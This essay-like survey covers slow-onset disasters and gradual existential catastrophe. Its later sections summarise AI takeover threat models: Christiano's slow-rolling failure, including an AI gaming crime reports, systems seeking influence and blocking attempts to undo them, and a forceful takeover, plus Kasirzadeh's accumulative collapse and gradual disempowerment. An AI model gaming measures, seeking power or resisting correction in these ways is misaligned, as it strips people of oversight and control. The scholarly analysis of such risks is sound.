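E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, made the best-known case for not counting slow events as disasters. He was inclined to exclude "all very diffused events", including traditional droughts and famines and certain kinds of epidemics, because he saw a disaster as an immediate crisis or emergency. He wrote the chapter that makes this case alone, though later writers often credit it to both editors of the 2005 book in which it appeared.

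Quarantelli believed researchers were trying to make one word cover too much. For example, he considered a catastrophe different from a disaster in kind as well as in size. A catastrophe hits most or all of a community, so people who lose their homes cannot stay with friends and relatives nearby. Emergency services lose their own buildings, local officials cannot do their usual jobs, and most everyday activities stop at once. He classed Hurricane Andrew and the Kobe earthquake as catastrophes. A planner who expects an ordinary disaster will provide too few shelters for a catastrophe. The Buffalo Creek flood nearly meets this definition of a catastrophe, although it killed only 125 people.

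He thought grouping famines with earthquakes would cause similar confusion, since some findings about famines and droughts contradict what researchers believe about disasters in general. Barton, for example, writes that victims of physical disasters in modern Western societies usually start helping themselves fairly competently, whereas other kinds of mass deprivation seem to produce fatalism and self-blame. Quarantelli preferred to call famines "social problems".

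He was less sure of this than his critics sometimes suggest, and he admitted that the field's treatment of slow events was murky and needed far more work. He asked what theoretical reason his colleagues had for ignoring AIDS when some of them cited the Black Death, which had spread across a continent over decades. He suspected that they could ignore famines partly because famines did not happen in the developed countries where they worked. Famine researchers had their own group at the World Congress of Sociology, and he believed he was the only person who belonged to both that group and the disaster researchers' group.

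### The replies

Quarantelli's argument depends on a clear line between sudden and slow events, and the sociologist Eric Hsu doubts that there is one. *Disasters without Borders* (Yamori and Goltz, 2021) summarises his point that researchers count both earthquakes and hurricanes as rapid, although an earthquake lasts seconds or minutes and a hurricane takes days to approach and strike. This shows that "rapid" is vague, but the word can still be useful, because the days of a hurricane are much closer to the minutes of an earthquake than to the decades of the AIDS epidemic.

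The 1995 Chicago heat wave lasted about as long as a hurricane and killed more people than Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake or the Oklahoma City bombing. Yet according to the foreword to *What Is a Disaster?*, journalists in the city debated whether it was truly a disaster. Speed can't explain their doubts, but most of the victims died separately, many of them alone at home, and the heat left no ruins to photograph. When people say that a harm is too slow to be a disaster, they may sometimes mean that it is too scattered or too hard to see.

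Hsu also thinks the reasoning is circular. If slow disruptions are social problems because they are not disasters, and are not disasters because disasters are sudden, nobody has explained why disasters have to be sudden. Something can also be both a disaster and a social problem. Quarantelli does have an independent reason for separating the two, which is that people behave differently in sudden and slow events. But researchers could make that distinction by recognising two kinds of disaster.

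Barton had already suggested a way to do this. In the 1960s he worried that governments would use studies of tornadoes to argue that a country could cope with nuclear war, so he proposed a much broader category, "collective stress", in which many members of a society fail to receive the conditions of life they expect from it. He divided it by tempo (sudden, gradual or chronic) and by whom it affects (a nation, a region, a locality or a social group), which gives twelve types. An ethnic massacre is sudden and affects a group, a famine is gradual and regional, and enslavement is chronic and affects a group. The sudden local and regional disasters that sociologists usually studied make up only two of the twelve types.

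Barton's category is too broad to define disaster, since it includes corporate layoffs and obsolete occupations. The category also depends on what people expect, which he concedes makes it hard to classify people who have become resigned to poverty or slavery. Hsu (2019), in *Must disasters be rapidly occurring?*, more modestly proposes keeping the concept of disaster and dividing it into types by speed. He agrees with Quarantelli that speed matters, and adds that slow disasters may do more harm than sudden ones because people come to regard them as everyday problems.

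The death toll is another reason to include slow disasters, since a study of disasters that left out famine would miss most of the deaths. Barton reports that famines killed about 75 million people in the twentieth century, more than ten times as many as earthquakes, storms and floods combined.

Quarantelli also expected that narrower terms would help planners. Staupe-Delgado's literature review, *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards* (2019), gives reason to doubt this. It found that most publications that mention slow hazards do so only to say they will not cover them. Slow hazards should be easier to manage because there is more time to act, but governments often ignore the warnings until the damage is needlessly expensive to reverse. His paper for the United Nations, *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*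 (2019), adds that slow disasters often fall outside the remit of disaster agencies and seem less severe because their effects are spread over a wide area.

The same paper also says that general-purpose disaster plans, which work well for sudden disasters, are usually wrong for slow ones. This supports Quarantelli's view that the two need different treatment. Agencies are probably more likely to develop suitable plans for famines if they call them disasters and that word determines who has the authority and money to act, although a government could also give another agency the job.

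Katsuya Yamori and James Goltz, writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, argue that the older definition had left researchers unprepared for the two most important disasters of their time. By March 2021, Covid-19 had killed about 2.7 million people by official counts and spread past nearly every boundary that governments set to contain it. Disaster planners normally divide their work into preparedness, response, recovery and mitigation, but countries that thought they were recovering from the virus kept having to return to response. In Japan, a survey repeated over two weeks in April 2020 found that people were becoming less confident that they could keep up precautions, even as infections rose. Yamori and Goltz think uncertainty about when the crisis would end contributed to respondents' anxiety.

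The sociologists who proposed calling climate change a disaster fear that treating it as a social problem would make it seem less urgent, so that governments would respond only to the worst storms and floods. That is plausible, but a new label may not add much urgency, since climate change had already received enormous attention for decades before they proposed it.

### Whether every disaster is slow

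Some researchers, including James Lewis in 1988, have gone further and argued that all disasters are slow once one takes into account the local conditions that make people susceptible. In January 2010, for example, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later, an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy killed about 500 people in Chile. The Haitian earthquake was closer to a capital city, but much of the difference came from decades of poverty and weak construction in Haiti and strict building rules in Chile. On this view, the Haitian disaster began generations before the earthquake.

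This is persuasive as an account of causes, and it corrects a habit of blaming nature for deaths that better buildings would have prevented. But it does not separate the causes of a disaster from the disaster itself. Quarantelli warned against this when he asked researchers to keep the conditions for something separate from its characteristics and consequences. If a badly built school stands for forty years without an earthquake, its pupils have been in danger but have not suffered a disaster.

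The distinction between sudden and slow disasters also matters to responders. Rescuers have hours or days to reach someone under a collapsed building, while officials may have months to bring in grain before a failed harvest becomes a famine. Anyone who calls both disasters slow will need other words for this difference.

The literary scholar Rob Nixon introduced the term "slow violence" in a 2011 book about environmental damage and the poor. He meant destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning by toxic waste or by the remains of weapons after a war, and that people usually do not recognise as violence. The word "violence" implies that somebody may be responsible, so the term suits a factory poisoning a river better than a drought that nobody caused.

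In 2020, Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard defined a "creeping crisis" as a threat to important values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time. Smaller events give early signs of it, it gets varying amounts of attention, and the authorities do too little about it. The last condition makes the term useful for studying governments but awkward for classifying harms, because an epidemic that the authorities handled well would not count, even if it spread just as slowly as one they neglected.

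### What the United Nations counts

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) has defined a disaster as a sudden, calamitous event. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) also recognizes slow-onset disasters. Its *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* defines a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time" and lists drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease among its examples.

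UNDRR's definition of disaster has no minimum size. A small-scale disaster affects only local communities but requires help from outside them. A large-scale disaster affects a society and requires national or international help. Neither category depends on the number of deaths, so a flood that killed nobody could count as large if the government had to ask other countries for help. UNDRR notes that the effects of frequent disasters can accumulate or become chronic.

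UNDRR's definition of sudden disasters confuses speed with surprise, since it says they result from a hazardous event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly". Read literally, this would make a drought that nobody had forecast sudden, however slowly it developed. The word "event" poses a similar difficulty, because UNDRR attributes every disaster to hazardous events. According to the Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *Slow Onset*, the UN's humanitarian office instead defines a slow-onset emergency as one that does not arise from a single, distinct event. Such an emergency often arises from several events together, which describes most famines better.

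### Three meanings of "gradual"

People disagree partly because "gradual" can mean a slow onset, a long duration, or a point of no return that comes late or goes unnoticed. The Chernobyl disaster had a sudden onset but a long duration. The reactor exploded in seconds, and forty years later people still cannot live in much of the area around it.

Covid-19 is also a better example of long duration than of slow onset. Only ten weeks passed between China's first report to the World Health Organization and the declaration of a pandemic, and by then hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed. The difficulties that Yamori and Goltz describe, such as not knowing whether to respond or recover, came mostly from how long the pandemic lasted.

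The Somali famine of 2011 began slowly. The rains failed in late 2010, and forecasters warned for months of what might follow before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. The crisis killed an estimated 258,000 people in about a year and a half, many of them before the declaration. But families approaching a famine often see clearly the point beyond which they cannot recover. When Alex de Waal studied the famine of 1984–85 in Darfur, he found that people went hungry rather than sell their animals or eat their seed, because without them they would have had no livelihood when the rains returned.

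The official test for famine is biased against slow deaths because it uses a daily rate. If hunger killed 100,000 people in a year in an area of two million, one person in twenty would have died, but the rate would be about 1.4 deaths a day per 10,000 people, below the threshold of two. A smaller area could meet the threshold with only 4,000 deaths in three months.

AIDS had a slow onset in a different way. American doctors first described the disease in 1981, but the virus had been spreading among people since the early twentieth century. Without treatment, AIDS typically develops about ten years after infection. The epidemic has also lasted a long time. UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease, estimates that it had killed about 44 million people by the end of 2024. Its points of no return were mostly invisible, because infection happens in a moment, usually without the person noticing,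 and almost nobody has ever been cured. The epidemic had probably spread too far to contain before anyone knew it existed.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible depends partly on the available remedies. An HIV infection acquired in 1985 usually meant an early death. Since combination treatment arrived in 1996, people who can get the drugs have been able to live with the virus for decades.

Sea-level rise is gradual in all three senses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found in 2021 that the average sea level had risen by about 20 centimetres since 1901 and would keep rising for centuries, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond slowly to warming. The panel expects a rise of two to three metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C. The point of no return therefore comes long before most of the harm, and a coastal town or a whole atoll state may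 lose its long-term future before it floods. Recovery, in the sense of a return to how things were, may never be possible.

The five-year limit in the forecasters' definition of global catastrophe excludes harms that last a long time but not those that start slowly. A danger could build up for fifty years, then kill a tenth of humanity in one year, and still count. A slow onset gives governments time to respond to warnings, while a long disaster requires them to keep funding a response after public interest has faded. If the point of no return is hard to see, they have to act before they can show much harm. This last problem is also the main worry about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence to AI.

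### Attention and money

The best-known evidence that slow disasters get less attention comes from Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), which covers about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so a simple correlation would not show that coverage causes aid. Eisensee and Strömberg instead looked at disasters that coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, because that news doesn't affect how much help the victims need. The United States was less likely to send relief at those times, and they concluded that news coverage influences its decisions.

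They also estimated how many deaths different kinds of disaster need to have the same chance of coverage on American television news. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 40,000 would have to die in a food shortage, according to Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017). The figure comes from a statistical model that holds other factors equal, so it does not mean that networks ignored every famine with fewer deaths. Speed is also not the only possible explanation. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), victims of volcanoes and earthquakes receive relief at the expense of victims of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, but also of cold waves, which can arrive overnight.

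Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage strongly favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over droughts, extreme temperatures and floods. Since many floods are sudden, a disaster may need striking pictures as well as speed to attract foreign coverage. Journalists also need access. Barton notes that the world's press barely covered the 1976 earthquake in Tangshan, China, which killed about 250,000 people, because the government kept foreigners out.

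A free press seems to help prevent famine by embarrassing governments into acting, as the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen have argued. But Barton points out that in India, which had a free press, early deaths from malnutrition, bad water and poor health care never caused the same outcry as famine, even though they accumulated year after year until they equalled the toll of the great famines under authoritarian governments.

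The evidence about money is more mixed. Waygood and colleagues tracked international funding to nine countries for 18 months after droughts, floods, cyclones, earthquakes and epidemics. Humanitarian money for rapid crises often arrived reasonably fast, but money for droughts arrived extremely slowly. Donors had arranged only 2.3 percent of the funding in advance, a missed opportunity especially for droughts, which give so much warning.

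Aid that arrives late is not necessarily smaller, however. IFRC (2018) looked at 40 UN-coordinated appeals from 2017, all but one of which fell short of their targets. The appeal for Hurricane Irma, a sudden disaster, was the worst funded, receiving 17 percent of the amount requested, while the appeal for the long crisis in Iraq received 94 percent. Neither the type of crisis nor its duration was enough to predict the shortfall. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that slow disasters get less aid.

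Many aid workers also believe that donors wait for an official declaration of famine before they pay. The Feinstein International Center, a research centre at Tufts University, traces this belief to Somalia in 2011 and finds that the evidence since then does not support it. Even in Somalia, part of the delay came from counter-terrorism rules rather than the famine's slowness. The rules restricted what Western donors could fund there, and negotiating a way around them took months.

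## Existential catastrophe without a decisive moment

Disaster researchers disagree about whether a famine that takes years is a disaster. A similar disagreement exists about existential catastrophe, because humanity might lose most of its future through a long series of changes, none of which would look like a catastrophe by itself.

Toby Ord's definition excludes an existential catastrophe without a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. He reasons that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history, the point where humanity failed.

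Requiring a decisive moment has some practical advantages. Without that requirement, someone could add up a century's wars, epidemics and bad laws and call the total an existential catastrophe, even if they were unrelated. The requirement also gives forecasters something they can date. Convergence Analysis points out that Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years includes slow disasters such as climate change only if their point of no return comes within that time.

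A decisive event does not have to be sudden or conspicuous. Ord's examples include an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which a committee could make without attracting attention. Kasirzadeh describes the decisive view as concerning "abrupt large-scale events". This fits most of the AI scenarios she discusses, but Ord requires only a turning point, whether fast or slow.

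*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a definition from risk management, in which an event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". A change that takes fifty years could count as an event under this definition. The difficult cases are those in which no part of the change is decisive.

### Whimpers, boring apocalypses and slow failures

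Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk referred to an "adverse outcome", which need not come from a single event, and his category of "whimpers" was gradual by definition. In his main example, evolution erodes what we value without any need for an attack. Beings that spend all their time working and copying themselves outcompete those that also make friends, tell jokes or enjoy music, until hardly anyone does these things.

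Liu, Lauta and Maas introduced the term "boring apocalypses" in 2018. They objected that researchers concentrated on hazards with a single origin and a direct route to extinction, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus. They argued that interacting social, cultural and natural processes could lead to outcomes just as bad, even if none of them would count as a global risk alone. They also warned that focusing on spectacular hazards could leave humanity more exposed to less dramatic ones.

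The best-known version of this idea for AI is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expects machine learning to make society better at getting what it can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, so an AI system told to reduce crime might become very good at discouraging reports. As such systems do more of the world's work, people gradually lose the ability to steer the world towards anything that is hard to measure. Christiano doubts that failure will look like a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise, but he also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a breakdown.

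On the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano explained why the slow version might be irreversible. He compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who do the work people have delegated to them. Anyone who tried to undo the arrangement would have no other workforce to use, and the employees could stop the attempt. People might gradually lose the ability to reverse course, with no single moment at which it was taken from them.

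A catastrophe without a decisive moment could still be over in a few years. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a partial loss of control would be unstable. If people still had AI systems that did roughly what they wanted, they would use them to build better ones and repair the damage, but if they had lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would follow the slow failure fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to prevent the outcome, though he conceded that it might look brief to an onlooker.

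### Losing 3 percent a year

Suppose that the expected value of humanity's future starts at 100 and falls each year by 3 percent of what remains. It drops just below 50 after 23 years and below 10 after 76. The cumulative loss meets Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe after 23 years if a "large fraction" means 50 percent, or after 76 years if it means 90 percent, even though no single year's loss exceeds 3 points.

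On a strict reading of Ord's requirement, no existential catastrophe has occurred in the slow case. This is hard to accept, because humanity has lost as much as it would have if a dictator had seized power and removed 78 percent of the outlook's value in one day. That seizure would count as an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent level.

Another approach is to look for a point of no return. This works well for something like sea-level rise, where warming can commit the world to centuries of flooding, but the 3 percent example has no such point. The outlook drops below 50 in the twenty-third year, from 51.2 to 49.6, but this loss is slightly smaller than the previous year's, so calling that year the catastrophe would be arbitrary.

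The remaining possibility is that the whole period is the catastrophe. Under one definition Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe occurs *between* two times if the outlook is worse at the later time by a large enough fraction, however far apart the two times are. But if the decline continues, every 23-year period qualifies, so there is one catastrophe from 2030 to 2053 and another from 2031 to 2054. The definition also covers losses that are decades apart and have separate causes. If a war, a pandemic and a failed world constitution each removed 21 percent of what remained, they would together leave 49 percent of the original value.

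That last result is the kind of "bad in sum" catastrophe that Ord wanted to exclude. A reasonable compromise is to treat a series of losses as one catastrophe only if they have a common cause or if each makes the next more likely. The overlapping periods are then different choices about where one process starts and ends, much as historians disagree about when the Roman Empire began to fall.

Expected value already takes account of what is likely to happen later. If the evidence showed that the decline would certainly continue to the end, the expected value would already be almost nothing. In the example, it can fall as slowly as 3 percent a year only if there is a real chance each year that people will stop the decline. When it is 50, for instance, a 3 percent chance of restoring it to 100 roughly balances a 97 percent chance of a fall to 48.5. If the decline became inevitable at some point,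 that point would be the decisive moment, so a catastrophe without one has to be a long series of missed chances to stop the decline.

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, a policy that would prevent one year's loss seems to rank below any policy that would prevent an existential catastrophe, because a 3 percent loss is far too small to count as one. A government that reasoned this way every year would lose half the future's expected value in 23 years without ever breaking the rule. It would do better to apply the rule to its whole course of action. It should also act early if the effort required is the same, since preventing the first year's loss saves 3 percent of the original value and preventing the fiftieth year's saves about two thirds of a percent. Nobody could detect a 3 percent change in the expected value of the future, so governments would have to watch more measurable signs, such as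 how many important decisions people can still overrule.

### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive and accumulative pathways by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Her example of a decisive pathway is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, factories and power stations because they help it make more paperclips, and each gain leaves people less able to stop it. The harm comes from one source and reaches almost every part of society, and nothing effectively counteracts it.

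An accumulative pathway begins with many AI systems, none of which needs to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh explains it with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another.

1. AI systems cause limited harms in different places. Fake videos make people distrust the news, for example, while automated trading makes markets less stable.
2. The harms spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the armed forces.
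3. They reinforce one another. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to recover from each disruption, until a fairly small shock causes a collapse that it cannot reverse.

She compares this to greenhouse gases, which do serious damage in total although each emission seems minor.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy is divided into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. People can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators.

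Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

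Each link in this chain is fairly plausible, but the last is the hardest to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. That interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but it does not show that the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step of such a pathway needs its own evidence, including the failure of recovery. The scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a serious possibility, so it is certainly a global catastrophe but may or may not be an existential one.

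The accumulative pathway begins slowly but also ends suddenly. In Kasirzadeh's definition, harms build up "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Ord could accept the whole scenario and date the catastrophe to the night of the cyberattack.

A gradual rise in risk can be an existential catastrophe even if a later attack makes the collapse certain. Suppose the outlook would be worth 100 with no risk of permanent collapse and nothing after one. Over fifteen years, the chance of collapse rises from 1 percent to 60 percent, and then an attack makes it certain. The outlook falls from 99 to 40 during the build-up and from 40 to 0 in the attack. The build-up therefore does more damage than the attack, and it destroys about 60 percent of the expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 percent. A government that prevented the attack but changed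 nothing else would only have gained time until the next shock.

Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI systems to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she wants many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Losing control without a collapse

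Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires no triggering event or collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and consumer choice. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could remove this dependence, which we hardly notice because it has always been there.

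In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. If AI systems become better and cheaper at nearly all mental work, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but not for software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. Workers then no longer receive most of the income, so businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

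As AI systems replace people as artists and even as companions, culture could change in a similar way. People would have less say in which ideas and stories spread, and AI systems could exploit their weaknesses. States now rely on citizens' work for much of their tax revenue, which gives governments a reason to listen to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen. It might also use AI to influence what its citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise against it.

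The obvious remedy is to use one of these systems to protect people in the others, for example by passing laws that keep people in jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that stand to profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion, and would become richer as a result. This could happen without AI systems planning a takeover or even disobeying anyone.

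The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may stay as rich or become richer through investments or government payments, but they control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all of it serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI systems use land, energy and raw materials more profitably and drive up their prices. This could end in extinction.

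| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Ordinary decisions to use AI instead of people |
| Triggering event | The system's bid for control | A shock that a healthier society would survive | None needed |
| State of society just before the end | Possibly normal | Unrest, distrust and repeated crises | Possibly rapid economic growth |
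| Final state | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Collapse of civilisation | Institutions that still work, but not for people |

A monitoring body that looked for growing instability might catch an accumulative catastrophe but miss gradual disempowerment entirely. The society in Kasirzadeh's scenario is visibly breaking down in 2040, whereas one heading toward relative disempowerment could have rising incomes, little unrest and a booming stock market.

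### Whether disempowerment would be existential

Absolute disempowerment that ended in extinction would be existential by any usual definition, but relative disempowerment is a less clear case. According to a review of *The Precipice*, Ord recognises three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Relative disempowerment, if it is existential at all, belongs with dystopia, although the people living under it might be comfortable.

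Kulveit and colleagues say that if humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends, this would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life never fell below its present level. The size of the loss depends partly on how the resources are used. Suppose people keep 1 percent of the economy forever and live on it as well as we do now. If AI systems spend the other 99 percent on vast calculations that benefit no one, most of the good lives the future could have contained will never exist. If they spend it on beings whose lives go well, possibly including themselves, much of the future's value may remain even though people have lost control. Someone who thinks human self-government is a large part of what makes the future valuable would count both cases as existential catastrophes, while someone who cares only about total well-being would count only the first.

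Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this calculation by treating permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right, even if people survive and prosper. They require that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this standard, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems.

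The word "realistic" matters because people might keep the legal right to switch the systems off long after they had come to depend on them for food, medicine and news. If they were almost certain never to use that right, most of the expected value would already be gone, as with the dictatorship that people had a 1 percent chance of overthrowing.

### Which harms add up

Some harms are part of an existential catastrophe, while others only make one more likely. One can usually tell them apart by asking whether the long-term loss would remain if no later disaster happened. In gradual disempowerment, workers' loss of income is part of the catastrophe, because people who lose their income also lose some of their influence, whatever happens next. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the flood of disinformation is mostly what Ord calls a risk factor, because it affects humanity's long-term future by making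 people less able to cope with the blackouts. If no attack ever came, society might recover from most of the damage.

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied the idea of risk factors to AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argued that AI's known effects on the balance of power and the reliability of information could increase other dangers, such as nuclear war, even if nobody builds a system as capable as a person. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie similarly distinguished AI's risks from "risk amplifiers", such as competitive pressure and corporate indifference, that make all those risks more likely and more severe.

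One analysis may list a harm as a risk, while another treats it as a step towards a different risk. Grey and Segerie place mass unemployment among the accumulative risks, next to the erosion of knowledge and the concentration of power. Chin uses it as an example of a first effect that could lead to a worse one, the breakdown of society. Both descriptions can be correct, but someone who adds up probabilities has to choose one. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 4 percent without disinformation and 5 percent with it. If an analyst lists nuclear war at 5 percent and disinformation at 1 percent, the total of 6 percent counts the percentage point added by disinformation twice.

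Expected-value definitions blur the distinction further, since a large enough risk factor reduces the expected value of the future before anything terrible happens. Kennedy put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis as high as even. If such a war had been certain to destroy humanity's future, which it probably was not, the crisis would have reduced the future's expected value by up to half for a few days, until the danger passed. Most people would call that a narrow escape from a catastrophe. Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent seems to lead to the same conclusion, if we judge permanence in hindsight.

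Whether many smaller harms add up to a collapse depends mainly on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose AI causes 3 points of damage each year to society's ability to cope with shocks, and institutions repair a tenth of the accumulated damage every year. The damage levels off at 30 points, where repair equals new damage. If society collapses only when damage reaches 40 points, it will never collapse, however long the disruptions continue. If institutions repair only a twentieth each year, the damage rises towards 60 points and passes 40 after about 22 years.

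Distance and timing also matter. A hundred towns can help each other rebuild if they flood in different decades, but may not be able to if they all flood at once. Local changes can also put pressure on other places. If one country lets AI systems run its companies and gains a large advantage, its neighbours will find it harder to refuse to do the same, so the practice can spread worldwide without anyone having chosen it for the world.

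### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of gradual catastrophe leave out most of what would correct the decline. He says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in their scenarios mostly watch as society moves towards catastrophe.

People have seldom accepted disruptive technology so passively in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.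 Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

He also expects the effects to vary from place to place. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global. Shulman had suggested a similarly uneven outcome in his exchange with Christiano, with AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control.

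People may respond to a danger before it arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A prediction about AI could instead frighten people into preventing the predicted outcome. Jedlička calls the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI development the "social singularity", whether or not such AI ever exists.

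Jedlička's claim that the scenarios contain no corrective feedback is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's diagram, the accumulative pathway zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that neither paper examines organised opposition in any detail. Whether resisters lose presumably depends on how many there are and how early they start.

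The historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance to AI may also weaken with time, because a strike works only when the employer needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe that need disappearing. Writers could win concessions in 2023 because studios still needed scripts from people. If this is right, a public backlash would have a good chance of succeeding early on and a poor one later.

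Jedlička's critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much less reason to expect a good outcome, because resistance could also make things worse. He acknowledges that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that conflicts over AI may turn violent within or between states. Such violence might prevent gradual disempowerment but lead to something closer to Kasirzadeh's collapse, with a civil war in place of the cyberattack. He also doesn't rule out that events will follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

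It is uncertain how likely any of this is, because the arguments on both sides rest largely on incentives and historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. Their account predicts that the share of income going to workers should fall well below its long-standing level of about 60 percent as AI replaces them, which economists can check. A large fall would support the first part of their argument, but it would not show that the loss was permanent, because voters might still tax the profits and share them out, as some countries already do with oil.

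## Catastrophes that befall only some peoples or groups

Some peoples have lost control of their future, though humanity as a whole never has. Conquerors took their land, banned their ceremonies and sent their children to schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Many of these peoples had only a few thousand members, so even if all of them had died, the death toll would have been far below the thresholds for a global catastrophe. Some writers argue that such losses can still be existential catastrophes.

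1. A threat is existential only in relation to something whose existence it threatens.
2. Peoples, cultures and states are among the things whose existence matters.
3. An event that ends one of them is therefore an existential catastrophe for it, even if the rest of humanity is unharmed.

### Existential for whom?

Security scholars call the thing under threat the "referent object", or referent. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define referents as things that people see as existentially threatened and as having a legitimate claim to survive. Different kinds of referents face different threats to their existence. Bankruptcy ends a company, conquest can end a state, and a people can disappear if all its children grow up speaking another language and thinking of themselves as members of another nation.

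This supports the claim that threats are relative to a referent, although Buzan and his co-authors were explaining how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, not defining catastrophe. On their account, this happens when someone declares that a referent's existence is threatened and that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules, and the audience accepts it. They describe such claims without judging whether they are true or whether the referent is worth saving. They also observed that the claims work best on behalf of states and nations, because a single person seems too small to justify emergency measures and humanity has rarely inspired the same loyalty.

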